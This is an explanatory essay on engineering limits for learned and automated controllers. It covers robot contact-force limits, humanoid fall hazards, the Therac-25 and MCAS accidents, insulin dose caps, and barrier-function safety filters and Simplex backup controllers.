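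Padding makes the contact softer. A pad with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, in series with the chest, halves the combined stiffness and raises the permitted speed from 0.58 to 0.82 metres per second. For a free hand, the permitted speed doubles. A force of 280 newtons compresses the pad by 11 millimetres, so the pad must be thick enough not to be squeezed flat, at which point it would stop cushioning the contact. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* reports collision tests on two commercial arms, a UR10e and a KUKA iiwa. The arms were tested bare, with a passive skin that needs no electronics, and with an active skin that uses electronics to trigger a stop. The paper then compares the highest safe speeds with those given by the formula, both in its original form and with an added term for the skin.

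Limiting a motor's current limits its torque, because the two are roughly proportional. The limit is physical if the power supply cannot deliver more than a certain current, but a maximum set in the motor's drive is a software limit that a bad update can change. A fuse is also a physical device, but it lets through short surges that may last long enough to injure someone. None of these limits removes the momentum of an arm that is already moving.

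Torque monitoring stops the robot when the measured load differs from the expected load, usually too late to reduce the force of the first impact. In the model, the force peaks about 4 milliseconds after contact on a free hand and about 30 milliseconds after contact on the chest. A stop that takes 50 milliseconds misses both peaks, although it can prevent a long squeeze. The method also depends on correct settings. If the operator enters a payload of 2 kg and the gripper is holding 5 kg, the robot may register the extra weight as contact with a person. If the operator then raises the threshold to stop the false alarms, the robot may miss real contact. For robots above Class I, the new standard accepts safety functions with fewer than 4.43 dangerous failures per ten million hours, or about one in 260 years of continuous running, but that figure should not be expected to cover a wrong payload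 setting.

| Means | Works after a software fault? | Payload | Precision | Cycle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small motor | Yes | Low | Little effect | Slower acceleration |
| Low gearing | Yes, with the same motor | Low unless the motor grows | Harder to hold a position stiffly | Fast with light loads |
| Spring in the joint | Yes, for the first blow | Slightly lower | Arm sags and oscillates | Longer, while the arm settles |
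| Slip clutch | Yes, unless wear has changed its setting | Limited by the slip torque | Position lost after a slip | A restart after each slip |
| Padding | Yes | Slightly lower | Little effect, but a bulkier arm | Shorter, since speed can rise |
| Current limit | Only if the hardware fixes it | Lower | Little effect | Slower acceleration |
| Torque monitoring | No | Little effect | Little effect | Longer with every false stop |

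Contact limits can slow production considerably. An arm that carries parts over 1.2 metres takes about two seconds at 0.58 metres per second, but eight seconds at 0.15 metres per second, the limit where it could clamp a person's hand. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* criticizes most force-limiting methods for assuming that contact is always possible, which makes the robot move slowly even when the nearest person is across the hall. Some systems therefore let the arm speed up when nobody is close, but this makes safety depend on sensors again.

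Zanella and colleagues cite operational studies in which people working with robots cut cycle times by up to 50 per cent, compared with people working alone. Idle time fell by 85 per cent when the robots took account of human movements. These figures support using robots, but they do not show how much the force limits reduce productivity. Measuring that would require a comparison with the same robot working behind a fence.

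### Robots with learned policies

In many new robots, a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and joint positions into movements, replaces a fixed program. The speed calculation above assumes that the motors do nothing during the collision, but a policy that has not detected the contact may keep the robot pushing. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes the policy's output in its contact model, alongside the robot's inertia and the properties of the tissue.

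If the motors push with a constant force P while the robot is in contact with a clamped body part, the peak force becomes P + √(P² + v²Mk). For a clamped chest hit at 0.26 metres per second, a push of 50 newtons raises the peak from 140 newtons to about 200, and a push of 200 newtons raises it to more than 440. Motors that cannot exceed 50 newtons therefore limit the worst case at that speed to about 200 newtons.

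Pagliarani and colleagues observe that compliance, smooth shapes and low inertia reduce the severity of an impact even when active collision avoidance fails. They also caution that a soft-looking robot can do harm through speed, inertia, a hard edge, stored elastic energy or gravity. Control methods that make a robot yield usually guarantee stability, which doesn't ensure that an impact stays below an injury threshold. Where a software filter enforces the limit, they advise developers to build safety into the policy early. If the policy keeps generating unsafe movements, a filter that acts only at the limit may brake abruptly or have no safe command left.

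The calculation needs a payload mass and a contact area, but in a general-purpose robot the policy determines what the robot picks up, so both can change. A robot that clears tables may hold a sponge and then a carving knife. The designer has to assume the heaviest and sharpest object within reach, or keep such objects out of reach. Many of these robots also have arms at head height. Fraunhofer's limit for the forehead is 130 newtons at a stiffness of 233 newtons per millimetre, or roughly 0.04 joules, about a fortieth of the energy that ISO/TS 15066 permits at the chest.

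### Humanoids and the missing safe state

Cutting the power and applying the brakes puts most factory robots in a safe state. But a two-legged robot balances only by constantly adjusting its joints, so cutting the power makes it fall. An emergency stop that protects a person from the robot's arms may therefore drop the whole robot on them. If the robot weighs 60 kg and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules, 300 times the energy limit for the chest. The head of a stiff robot 1.7 metres tall, tipping over around its feet, hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. Weaker motors don't reduce the energy of the fall, because it comes from gravity.

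Few robot accidents have been publicly documented so far. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Unitree H1 humanoid that lost control during a test in July 2025 and damaged equipment, which reports attributed to a malfunction. It also cites a lawsuit in which Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at the humanoid maker Figure AI, alleges that the company's robots could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. If the allegation is true, the robots have no physical output limit that would protect a person's head, and that protection depends entirely on software.

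Existing standards leave out industrial robots that have to balance. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and that ISO 13482 does not cover robots in industrial settings. ISO 25785-1 is intended to fill this gap. According to ISO, it will set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning those that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It will cover two-legged and four-legged robots and those that balance on wheels. A later second part will cover integrating these robots into applications.

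The scope leaves out robots in homes and other non-industrial places, robots that people ride or wear, and robots whose speed and direction of travel an operator entirely controls. It would therefore not cover a humanoid that folds laundry in a flat.

The document is at the committee draft stage, and ISO's project page gives no target date. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, states in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put completion around mid-2028. The Robot Report published a forecast of 18 to 36 months for humanoid standards more generally. Novanta also says the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them, so the finished standard may not prescribe how a robot should stop.

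Meanwhile, designers have to find a safe state themselves. One option is a crouch or sitting position that the robot can hold with the power off, with its centre of mass low and above the feet. The legs have to keep working for a second or more to reach that position, so the stop button has to cut power to the arms first and leave the legs powered, preferably by their own battery and with a simple controller that does not depend on the learned policy. This makes the leg controller part of the safety function, and if it fails, the robot still falls. Locking all the joints at once is simpler, but a robot locked in mid-stride falls over.

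Other measures reduce the harm from a fall. A lighter robot with padded shoulders and head does less damage, and an overhead tether can catch it during tests. People can also stay outside the circle it could hit, whose radius is roughly the robot's height plus the reach of its raised arms. That works in a fenced test area but not for a robot that hands boxes to a worker. On a flat floor, the designer can often remove the hazard by mounting the same arms on a wide wheeled base with heavy batteries at the bottom. This robot stays upright when someone presses the stop button, but it cannot climb stairs.

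## Limiting dose, speed and control authority

A collision with a robot arm lasts a fraction of a second, so a limit on force at that moment addresses most of the harm. Drugs, radiation and aircraft controls can also do harm through a series of commands, each acceptable by itself. A designer who caps them has to decide what period the cap covers, what may reset the count, and whether hardware or code will enforce the cap.

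### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with a beam of electrons, or with X-rays produced from that beam. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the history from lawsuits and government files.

The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had earlier helped to build the Therac-20, which added a computer to a machine that could run without one. The Therac-20 kept its independent circuits for monitoring the electron beam and its mechanical interlocks, which physically block operation in an unsafe state. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for this work and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection.

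One programmer had written that software over several years, partly by reusing routines from an older machine. Several tasks shared the same memory without proper synchronisation, so the outcome could depend on which task reached it first. These race conditions played an important part in the accidents. None of the software had been learned from data.

AECL left software errors out of its 1983 safety analysis, assuming that testing had reduced them and noting that programs do not wear out. It gave the event "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion, without justification, and apparently counted only hardware faults in the computer. When reports of injuries arrived, the company trusted the machine, and in February 1986 it told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible. A hospital in Tyler, Texas, took its machine out of use after an overdose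 that March, found no electrical fault and restarted it on 7 April. Four days later, a second patient there received an overdose.

The Therac-20 contained related software errors, but nobody noticed them until after the Therac-25 accidents, because the Therac-20's interlocks had prevented any injuries. Its years of safe use had therefore shown only that the software and the interlocks were safe together. Similarly, if a learned model has worked behind a guard for five years without an accident, its owner may mistakenly take this as evidence that the guard is unnecessary. To find out whether it is, the owner needs a record of how often the guard intervened and what would have happened otherwise.

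The eventual repair to the Therac-25 included a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and shuts off the beam after one pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as independent protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. The circuit can't block the first pulse because it has to measure a pulse before it can react. It interferes with normal treatment only when the detector trips by mistake.

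In *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use. An assessor who finds a "hardware limit" in an AI system's design should check whether any code can disable it. Leveson and Turner point out that few computer-related accidents came from coding errors like those in the Therac-25. Most came from mistakes in the requirements, such as omitted conditions. A learned component never has complete requirements, so a hardware cap that works without them is even more useful.

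### Insulin pumps and the running total

In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, and every few minutes a controller decides how much insulin a pump should deliver. Too much insulin can make a person unconscious or kill them, while too little lets glucose climb, which is also dangerous if it lasts. Commercial systems have relied mainly on conventional control algorithms, but the limits around the controller work the same way when the controller is a neural network.

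If the pump's software caps each dose at 2 units of insulin and accepts a new command every five minutes, a faulty controller can deliver 24 units in an hour. An adult who needs 40 units a day would get more than half of that in an hour without any single command exceeding the cap.

An hourly cap of 4 units helps, but how much it helps depends on how the software counts the hour. If the count restarts on the hour, the pump can deliver 2 units each at 10:50, 10:55, 11:00 and 11:05, which makes 8 units in 15 minutes. Adding up the doses from the last 60 minutes at every command prevents this. The software also has to store past doses so that they survive a restart, or a crash will erase the count and the pump can deliver the full allowance again.

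Even a correct hourly cap covers too short a period, because insulin keeps working for several hours. If a pump capped at 4 units per hour delivers all 4 at the start of each hour, and the effect of each dose fades evenly over four hours, the patient has 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 units active just after the fourth dose.

The general relation is simple. If each command can add at most c, and a fraction a of the accumulated effect is left when the next command comes, the total approaches

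c / (1 − a)

If half the effect of each command remains when the next command arrives, the total can reach twice the cap. If 95 per cent remains, it can reach 20 times the cap. If nothing fades, the total grows for as long as the commands continue. A cap on each command therefore protects people only when the effect fades quickly compared with the time between commands, or when something else limits the number of commands.

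For insulin, the designer can cap the active amount directly. The software adds up what remains of earlier doses and refuses any new dose that would take the total above the cap. This requires an estimate of how fast the patient's body uses insulin. Because that rate varies, the designer has to assume a slow one.

Suspension works differently because it responds to the patient's condition, stopping the pump when glucose is low or about to become low. It cannot take back insulin already delivered. Suppose one unit lowers an adult's glucose by 2 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), and the pump stops at 4 mmol/L with 3 units still active. Those units could lower glucose by another 6 mmol/L, which is more than the 4 mmol/L remaining, so the person has to eat sugar. Suspension also depends on an accurate sensor. If the sensor reads 8 mmol/L when the true value is 4, the pump keeps delivering insulin.

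The reservoir physically limits the total dose. A pump filled with 200 units cannot deliver 201 before someone refills it, whatever its software does. But 200 units is five days' supply for the adult in the example, and delivering it all at once could be fatal. A 20-unit reservoir would be much safer but would need refilling twice a day.

| Limit | What enforces it | How to choose the number | What it costs |
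|---|---|---|---|
| Single dose | Software | Largest dose the patient normally needs | Large meals may need several doses |
| Dose per hour | Software with a stored record | Highest hourly need, including meals | Slower correction of high glucose |
| Active insulin | Software with a model of the patient | Largest drop in glucose the patient can safely absorb | Under-dosing if the model overstates what is still active |
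| Suspension | Software and the glucose sensor | Margin above dangerously low glucose | Missed insulin after a false low reading |
| Reservoir | Size of the container, or how far someone fills it | Time between refills | More frequent refills if it is small |

The same insulin dose can be safe for one patient and dangerous for another. Suppose one unit lowers an adult's glucose by 2 mmol/L but a small child's by 10. If both start at 8 mmol/L, a mistaken dose of 2 units takes the adult to 4, which is low but usually manageable with some sugar. The same dose could lower the child's glucose by 20 mmol/L, far more than the child has. A cap of 0.2 units would limit the child's drop to 2 mmol/L. But under that cap, an adult who needs 12 units for a meal would need 60 doses over five hours, and would have very high glucose in the meantime.

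The cap therefore has to be set for each patient, which adds a new source of error. Someone may type 20 instead of 2.0, or a child may get a pump that still has an adult's settings. A hard upper limit in a separate children's model of the pump would catch both mistakes, but it would mean making and stocking two models. As with sepsis, no cap can catch a dose within the permitted range that is wrong for the patient at that moment.

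### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known failure of a limit on control authority involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function that contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The crash in Indonesia in October 2018 killed 189 people, and the crash in Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 157. MCAS was a fixed control law with no machine learning.

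The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. According to the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2020), this makes the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow in some unusual situations, such as the approach to a stall. MCAS corrected the feel by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots raise and lower the nose mainly with the elevators, hinged surfaces on the back of the stabiliser. If the stabiliser tilts too far, the elevators can no longer overcome it.

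In the 2012 design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, records that Boeing revised this limit in March 2016 to improve behaviour near a stall at low speed. The new maximum was 2.5 degrees at low speed, falling to 0.65 degrees at high speed. A control surface has less effect in slow air, so it has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing set the limit to give MCAS enough movement to work, and then had to show that the aircraft could tolerate it.

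Boeing kept the hazard classification at "major", two steps below "catastrophic" on the four-step scale, because it reasoned that an unwanted activation was worse at high speed, where the limit had barely changed. In the simulator, pilots could counter the movement with the elevators alone. KNKT examines two hazards, MCAS running once to its maximum and MCAS running for three seconds, both defined as single events.

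But MCAS could act repeatedly. The pilots could interrupt or reverse it with electric trim switches on the control wheel, but releasing a switch reset MCAS. If the angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which air meets the wing, still gave a high reading five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. The FAA notes that each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount regardless of its current position.

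The 2.5-degree limit on each MCAS activation gave little protection because successive movements added up. A stabiliser that starts level with the aircraft's centreline can move 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two full activations, totalling 5 degrees, are enough to take it to the end of its travel. If the pilots take back 1 degree after each activation, the net movement is 1.5 degrees each time, and the third activation reaches the end. At MCAS's rate of 0.27 degrees per second, a full activation takes about nine seconds. In the formula above, a is 1 because the stabiliser stays where the motor leaves it.

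The design assumed that pilots would use the switches to bring the aircraft fully back into balance each time, which would have prevented any build-up. On the flight before the Indonesian crash, the same aircraft had the same kind of fault, and the crew landed safely after using cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's motor. Physically removing the authority worked, but only because somebody diagnosed the problem in time. The accident crew had to find the cause while dealing with the other effects of a bad sensor, such as a vibrating control column and warnings about speed and altitude. Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser without those effects.

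MCAS also took its angle-of-attack reading from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. The left sensor on the Indonesian aircraft was a replacement that a repair shop had miscalibrated. Anchorage Daily News (2019) quotes the investigators' conclusion that MCAS should have had "a fail-safe design concept and redundant system".

KNKT's report describes a change similar to the Therac-25's, in which Boeing suspended an existing limit because it conflicted with a new function. On every 737, pulling back on the column operates switches that stop the stabiliser from trimming the nose down. MCAS has to trim the nose down while the pilot is pulling back, so Boeing modified one of the switching modules to suspend this protection while MCAS was active.

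Accounts differ somewhat on how carefully Boeing checked the larger authority. The requirements document that KNKT cites records new simulator sessions and engineering analysis after the change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel that included nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the hazard assessments were not consistently updated and that the documents sent to the FAA never evaluated MCAS as one complete function. Both accounts can be true, since a company can test a change without updating all its safety documents with the results. An assessor reading those documents could easily have missed that the larger movement, its repetition and the reliance on a single sensor were parts of the same problem.

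Boeing's redesign limits the total. The FAA describes these changes:

- MCAS can activate once for each period of high angle of attack, with a maximum of 2.5 degrees. If the pilots interrupt it, it may afterwards use only what is left of that allowance.
- When the angle of attack falls again, MCAS moves the stabiliser back by the amount it added.
- MCAS does not act on readings from two sensors that differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Boeing based this figure on the sensors' tolerances and normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft.
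- MCAS and the related speed trim function stop if the stabiliser passes a reference position, chosen so that the elevators can still control the aircraft.

The first change depends on how the software defines a new event. A faulty signal that swings between high and low could start one event after another, so Boeing added a filter for oscillating signals. The position limit is stronger because it holds however many events the software detects. It is also based on how much control authority the pilots need to keep, which is the right starting point.

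For any controller, learned or not, the limit must bound the accumulated effect, such as the position of an aircraft's stabiliser or the insulin still active in a patient. For a learned controller, the worst output to assume is the largest permitted command, repeated at every opportunity.

One drawback of the new limits is that when MCAS turns off because its sensors disagree, the control column is again lighter near a stall than the regulations require. Another is that the limits are implemented in software, though the FAA required a further cross-check between the two flight control computers to catch faulty commands from either one.

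### Speed

A cap on speed reduces both the energy of a collision and the distance needed to stop. A 50-kilogram delivery robot has 100 joules of kinetic energy at 2 metres per second and 25 joules at 1 metre per second. Its stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2b)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and b the deceleration. Suppose the robot's sensors may first see a person one metre away, at the corner of a corridor. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it can stop in time from 1.24 metres per second. On a wet floor, where the deceleration may be only 0.5, the highest safe speed is 0.78. A fixed cap has to use the lower figure, so the robot loses more than a third of its speed on dry days as well.

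Hardware can enforce a robot's speed cap on level ground, since an electric motor's top speed depends on its supply voltage and the gearing determines how fast the wheels turn at that speed. On a ramp, gravity can drive the robot faster, so the robot also needs a mechanical brake that engages above a set speed.

Designers sometimes cap the change in speed per command instead, to keep the ride smooth. This does not limit the speed itself, just as a cap on each insulin dose does not limit the total delivered. If each command can add 0.1 metres per second and the robot receives ten commands a second, it can reach 5 metres per second in five seconds, given a strong enough motor. A cap on speed also does not limit position. At 0.78 metres per second, the robot covers almost 8 metres in ten seconds, which may take it over the edge of a loading dock. A kerb too high for its wheels to climb would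 stop it at the edge.

### Data-centre cooling

Learned controllers already run some industrial equipment within limits set by its operators. In 2018 Google and DeepMind reported that they had given neural networks direct control of the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors and predicts how different cooling settings would affect energy use. It then selects the settings with the lowest predicted use among those that meet a list of safety constraints. The local control system checks these settings against the operators' own limits before applying them, and the operators can return to conventional control at any time.

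Here, conventional software enforces limits on temperatures, pressures and equipment settings. DeepMind said it deliberately kept the system to a narrower range than it could have used, giving up some of the possible savings. It reported cooling energy savings of about 12 per cent at first and around 30 per cent after some months. In later trials at two commercial sites, run with the building-technology company Trane, the savings were about 9 and 13 per cent. These are the developers' own figures, and they depend on how well the previous controls worked, so they are not a reliable guide to savings at other plants.

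The savings grew as the system gathered more data, but such improvement would be a problem if safety depended on the model. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text of TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement undermines earlier verification, because the behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. Limits outside the model do not have this problem. For example, a check that the chilled water is between 7 and 12 degrees works equally well before and after retraining.

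Such a check covers only one setting. Water at a permitted temperature can still let a room overheat if the fans are running slowly. Suppose a hall contains 1 megawatt of servers, and its air and equipment absorb 20 megajoules for each degree of warming. If the cooling stopped, the temperature would rise by 3 degrees a minute, or 15 degrees in the five minutes before the learned controller next acts. The hall therefore needs a separate thermostat that turns the cooling to full within seconds, wired so that the learned controller cannot override it. If that fails too, the servers can switch themselves off before they are damaged. Shutting down is expensive for the operator, but it gives a data centre a safe state that a patient with too much insulin, or an aircraft in flight, does not have.

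## Limits that change with the state of the system

A moving vehicle, unlike a server hall, cannot avoid harm just by switching off, because its momentum keeps it moving after the brakes engage. A command that is harmless ten metres from a wall may therefore make a collision certain at two metres. A fixed speed cap ignores this difference, so the limit has to depend on the state of the system, meaning its position, its speed and anything else that determines where it can go next.

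### Stopping within the available distance

A robot can stop before an obstacle if its stopping distance, vt + v²/(2b), is no more than the available distance d. As before, t is the delay before the brakes act and b the deceleration. The highest safe speed is therefore

v = √(b²t² + 2bd) − bt

With 2 metres available, a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the speed limit is about 2.9 metres per second.

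Suppose the robot is moving at exactly that speed, and the AI component commands it to hold the speed for another tenth of a second. The robot touches nothing during that time, but it is then 1.7 metres from the wall and still needs 2 metres to stop. No later command can prevent the collision, and even with full braking the robot hits the wall at about 1.3 metres per second.

A fixed speed cap can ensure that a machine stops before hitting an obstacle only if the designer sets the cap for the shortest distance at which an obstacle may appear. If that distance is half a metre, the cap is 1.2 metres per second everywhere. A limit that adjusts to the measured distance allows 2.9 metres per second when the obstacle is 2 metres away and 7.2 metres per second when it is 10 metres away.

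The delay includes the time the computer takes to work out a response. If the delay rises from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, the limit at 2 metres falls from 2.9 to 2.3 metres per second, so slow model inference lowers the safe speed. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned robot control, notes that the robot and its surroundings keep changing while the model computes, which can make a target outdated before the robot acts on it.

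Large robot policies are slow by this measure. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) reports timings for a policy that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. One call took 343 milliseconds on a laptop's graphics processor, or 177 after some trimming. Each call produces ten commands, which the arm carries out over half a second before the policy receives a new image. A vehicle that worked the same way might not respond for about 0.85 seconds to an obstacle that appeared just after an image was taken, and its safe speed at 2 metres would be only about 1.75 metres per second.

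The safety filter that Agarwal placed after the policy needs about 2 milliseconds per command. If a supervisor can brake without waiting for the policy, the delay excludes the policy's computing time and comes mainly from the sensors and the brakes. Some supervisors are slow because they simulate many possible movements. *Shield-Loco* (2026) runs such a filter alongside a four-legged robot's walking policy, which keeps issuing commands 50 times a second, so a late result from the filter makes its plan out of date but doesn't make the robot fall.

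The calculation also assumes that the obstacle stays still. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the gap closes faster, and the speed limit at a distance of 2 metres drops from 2.9 to about 1.7 metres per second. The designer has to assume some top speed for people, and a runner may exceed it.

### The safe envelope

A check on position alone is not enough to show that a moving system is safe. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, gives the extreme example of a vehicle that is just touching a wall and moving towards it at the speed of light. The vehicle's position is still acceptable because it has not yet passed through the wall, but no motor can stop it from doing so.

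For a system with inertia, the safe envelope is therefore a set of accident-free states, from each of which the supervisor has at least one available command that keeps the system in the set. Control engineers call this a controlled-invariant set. For the robot facing a wall, ignoring the delay, it consists of the states in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/(2b). At 1 metre from the wall, a speed of 2 metres per second is inside the envelope because the robot needs only 0.67 metres to stop. A speed of 3 metres per second is outside it. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, 2 metres per second is outside as well, so the envelope, like the delivery robot's speed cap, must be calculated for the weakest braking.

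Kim simulated a filter that did not account for the time a robot needs to stop. A disc-shaped robot had to cross a space with ten round obstacles, and the filter checked only whether it would stay clear of them for the next 0.02 seconds. A robot that could change its velocity instantly had no collisions in 100 trials. One with inertia, which could accelerate at no more than 5 metres per second squared, collided in 87 to 93 per cent of trials, depending on its top speed. Even at 1 metre per second, that robot needs 0.2 seconds to stop, ten times the period the filter checked.

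### Barrier functions

A barrier function, h(x), measures how far inside the envelope the system is when its state is x. It is positive inside the envelope, zero at the edge and negative outside. For the robot and the wall, h can be the distance left over after braking, d − v²/(2b). A function qualifies as a control barrier function if, in every state inside the envelope, the actuators can carry out some command u for which

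ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the command, and α is a function that is zero when h is zero and rises with h. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but the maximum rate at which it may do so falls as the margin gets smaller and reaches zero at the edge.

The condition limits the robot's acceleration towards the wall to b(γh/v − 1). At 2 metres from the wall and 2 metres per second, h is 1.33 metres. If γ is 1 per second, the robot has to brake at 1 metre per second squared or more, but if γ is 2 per second, it may still accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared. With either value, it has to brake fully when h reaches zero. Full braking always satisfies the condition, so there is always a permitted command as long as the brakes work as assumed.

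A filter built on this condition changes the AI component's command as little as possible. In each control cycle it does the following:

1. It reads the proposed command and the measured state.
2. It calculates h and how fast each possible command would change it.
3. If the proposed command satisfies the condition and the actuators can carry it out, the filter passes it on unchanged.
4. If not, the filter finds the permitted command closest to it, usually the one with the smallest squared difference from the proposal.
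5. If no command is permitted, the filter uses a fallback that the designer chose in advance.

In the example with γ set to 1, a proposal to accelerate at 2 m/s² becomes braking at 1 m/s², while a proposal to brake at 1.5 m/s² goes through unchanged.

The choice of α affects both safety and performance. A low γ makes the robot slow down while it is still far from an obstacle, while a high γ lets it approach fast and brake late. Kim tested a related barrier function for the robot with inertia, with adjustable gains that serve the same purpose as γ. At the two lowest settings, the robot had no collisions at any top speed up to 5 metres per second. At the highest setting, it collided in 50 to 82 per cent of trials because this function, unlike the one above, can require more braking than the motors can deliver. Kim cautions that the trials without collisions do not prove the low settings safe.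 The mathematical guarantee applies only if the designer has shown that a permitted command exists throughout the envelope, within the real limits of the actuators. Kim objects that engineers often assume this without showing it.

Published filters differ in what they do when no command is permitted. Agarwal's filter passes on the policy's original command and records the event, which removes the protection when the system has run out of safe options. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) describes a filter that never exceeds the actuator limits but may relax the barrier condition, so it always produces a command, but that command may be unsafe. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a filter to choose the command with the least predicted harm. They tested it on a simulated humanoid standing near a protected region that represented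 a person. After a light push, the robot regained its balance and stayed clear of the region. After a hard push, it gave up its balance and fell away from the region. A two-legged robot has no safe state with the power off, so such a fall may be the best remaining outcome.

### Switching to a backup controller

A supervisor can also hand control to a simpler controller when the system gets close to the edge of the envelope, instead of correcting each command. This arrangement, the Simplex architecture, combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified controller, and a monitor that decides which of the two is in control. *GURU* (2026) credits the idea to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha and notes later uses in aircraft flight control and spacecraft. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to try out new controllers on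 safety-critical systems. The verified controller protects the system just as well when the new controller is a neural network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as constraining the learned controller's authority, not making it verifiable.

The monitor can check that the backup can still save the system by simulating the proposed command for one control cycle, then simulating the backup controller until the system reaches a safe state. It allows the command if the simulated run stays safe. Suppose the robot is 2 metres from the wall, moving towards it at 2.8 metres per second, and the AI component proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second. The robot would then be 1.71 metres from the wall, moving at 3 metres per second, and would need 2.1 metres to stop, so the monitor rejects the command.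 If the backup brakes now, the robot stops in 1.87 metres.

This test requires the simulated run to end in a known safe state. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports no safety violations with this method for a simulated car, which was known to be safe when standing still.

Switching has an advantage over filtering when the designer has a trusted backup but no good barrier function, because the backup's behaviour defines the envelope. Switching also returns the system to safer states, whereas a barrier filter only keeps it from crossing the edge of the envelope and may leave it at the edge for a long time. TR 5469 therefore suggests using the barrier condition to trigger a conventional controller that brings the system back to safer states.

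Switching takes all control away from the AI component, even when a small correction would have been enough. If the monitor returns control as soon as the system is back inside the envelope, the two controllers may alternate rapidly at the edge. The monitor can prevent this by waiting until the system reaches a second threshold further inside, but the backup then stays in control for longer. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a variant, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary switching.

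### A supervised robot arm

Agarwal's experiment measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of a filter on a learned policy. The policy, a general-purpose robot model called π0.5, had to move objects on a table without disturbing one designated hazard, such as a glass. At the start, a camera system located the hazard and fitted an ellipsoid around it, then tracked its movement. Five more ellipsoids covered the robot's gripper, wrist and forearm. Twenty times a second, the filter made the smallest change to the policy's command that kept the robot's ellipsoids apart from the hazard's. The policy did not need retraining.

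In simulation, across six patterns of hazard motion with 624 runs each, the share of runs in which the hazard was displaced by more than a millimetre fell from 65.6 per cent without the filter to 27.3 per cent with it. Counting only runs in which the robot touched the hazard, the share fell from 53.9 to 13.2 per cent. The policy completed its task in 62.9 per cent of runs without the filter and 61.4 per cent with it. This difference was not statistically significant, but a loss of more than three percentage points remains possible. The share of runs that succeeded without disturbing the hazard rose from 29.4 to 50.4 per cent.

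These averages partly hide the loss of performance. In separate tests with stationary hazards, the filter raised the share of runs that avoided the hazard but failed at the task from 1.5 to 21.9 per cent, turning many collisions into harmless failures. In tests on a real arm, with someone moving the hazard by hand, the arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 runs without the filter and 3 of 16 with it. Successful placements fell from 13 to 11, but 16 runs are too few to estimate the size of this loss.

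Better perception would have prevented only some of the collisions. In one pattern of hazard motion, the collision rate with the filter fell from 22.4 to 18.4 per cent when Agarwal gave the filter the hazard's exact shape and movement, so most of the remaining collisions had other causes. The filter did not account for the hazard's speed, only approximated how the arm's links move, and did not protect the elbow or upper arm. Inertia probably played a small part, since the hazard moved at only 5 centimetres per second. Kim argues that successes with arms that engineers model as stopping on command are weak evidence about systems that cannot stop quickly.

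How much a safety filter reduces performance varies widely between tasks. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a filter on a learned controller for a simulated cart balancing a pole cut the share of time steps outside the safety limits from 23 per cent to zero, with no measurable loss of performance. In *SAGE* (2026), a filter on a simulated human-robot team carrying a payload cut collisions from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand time steps. However, it worsened another hazard, as the team dropped the payload more often, and the success rate fell from 67.3 to 59.3 per cent.

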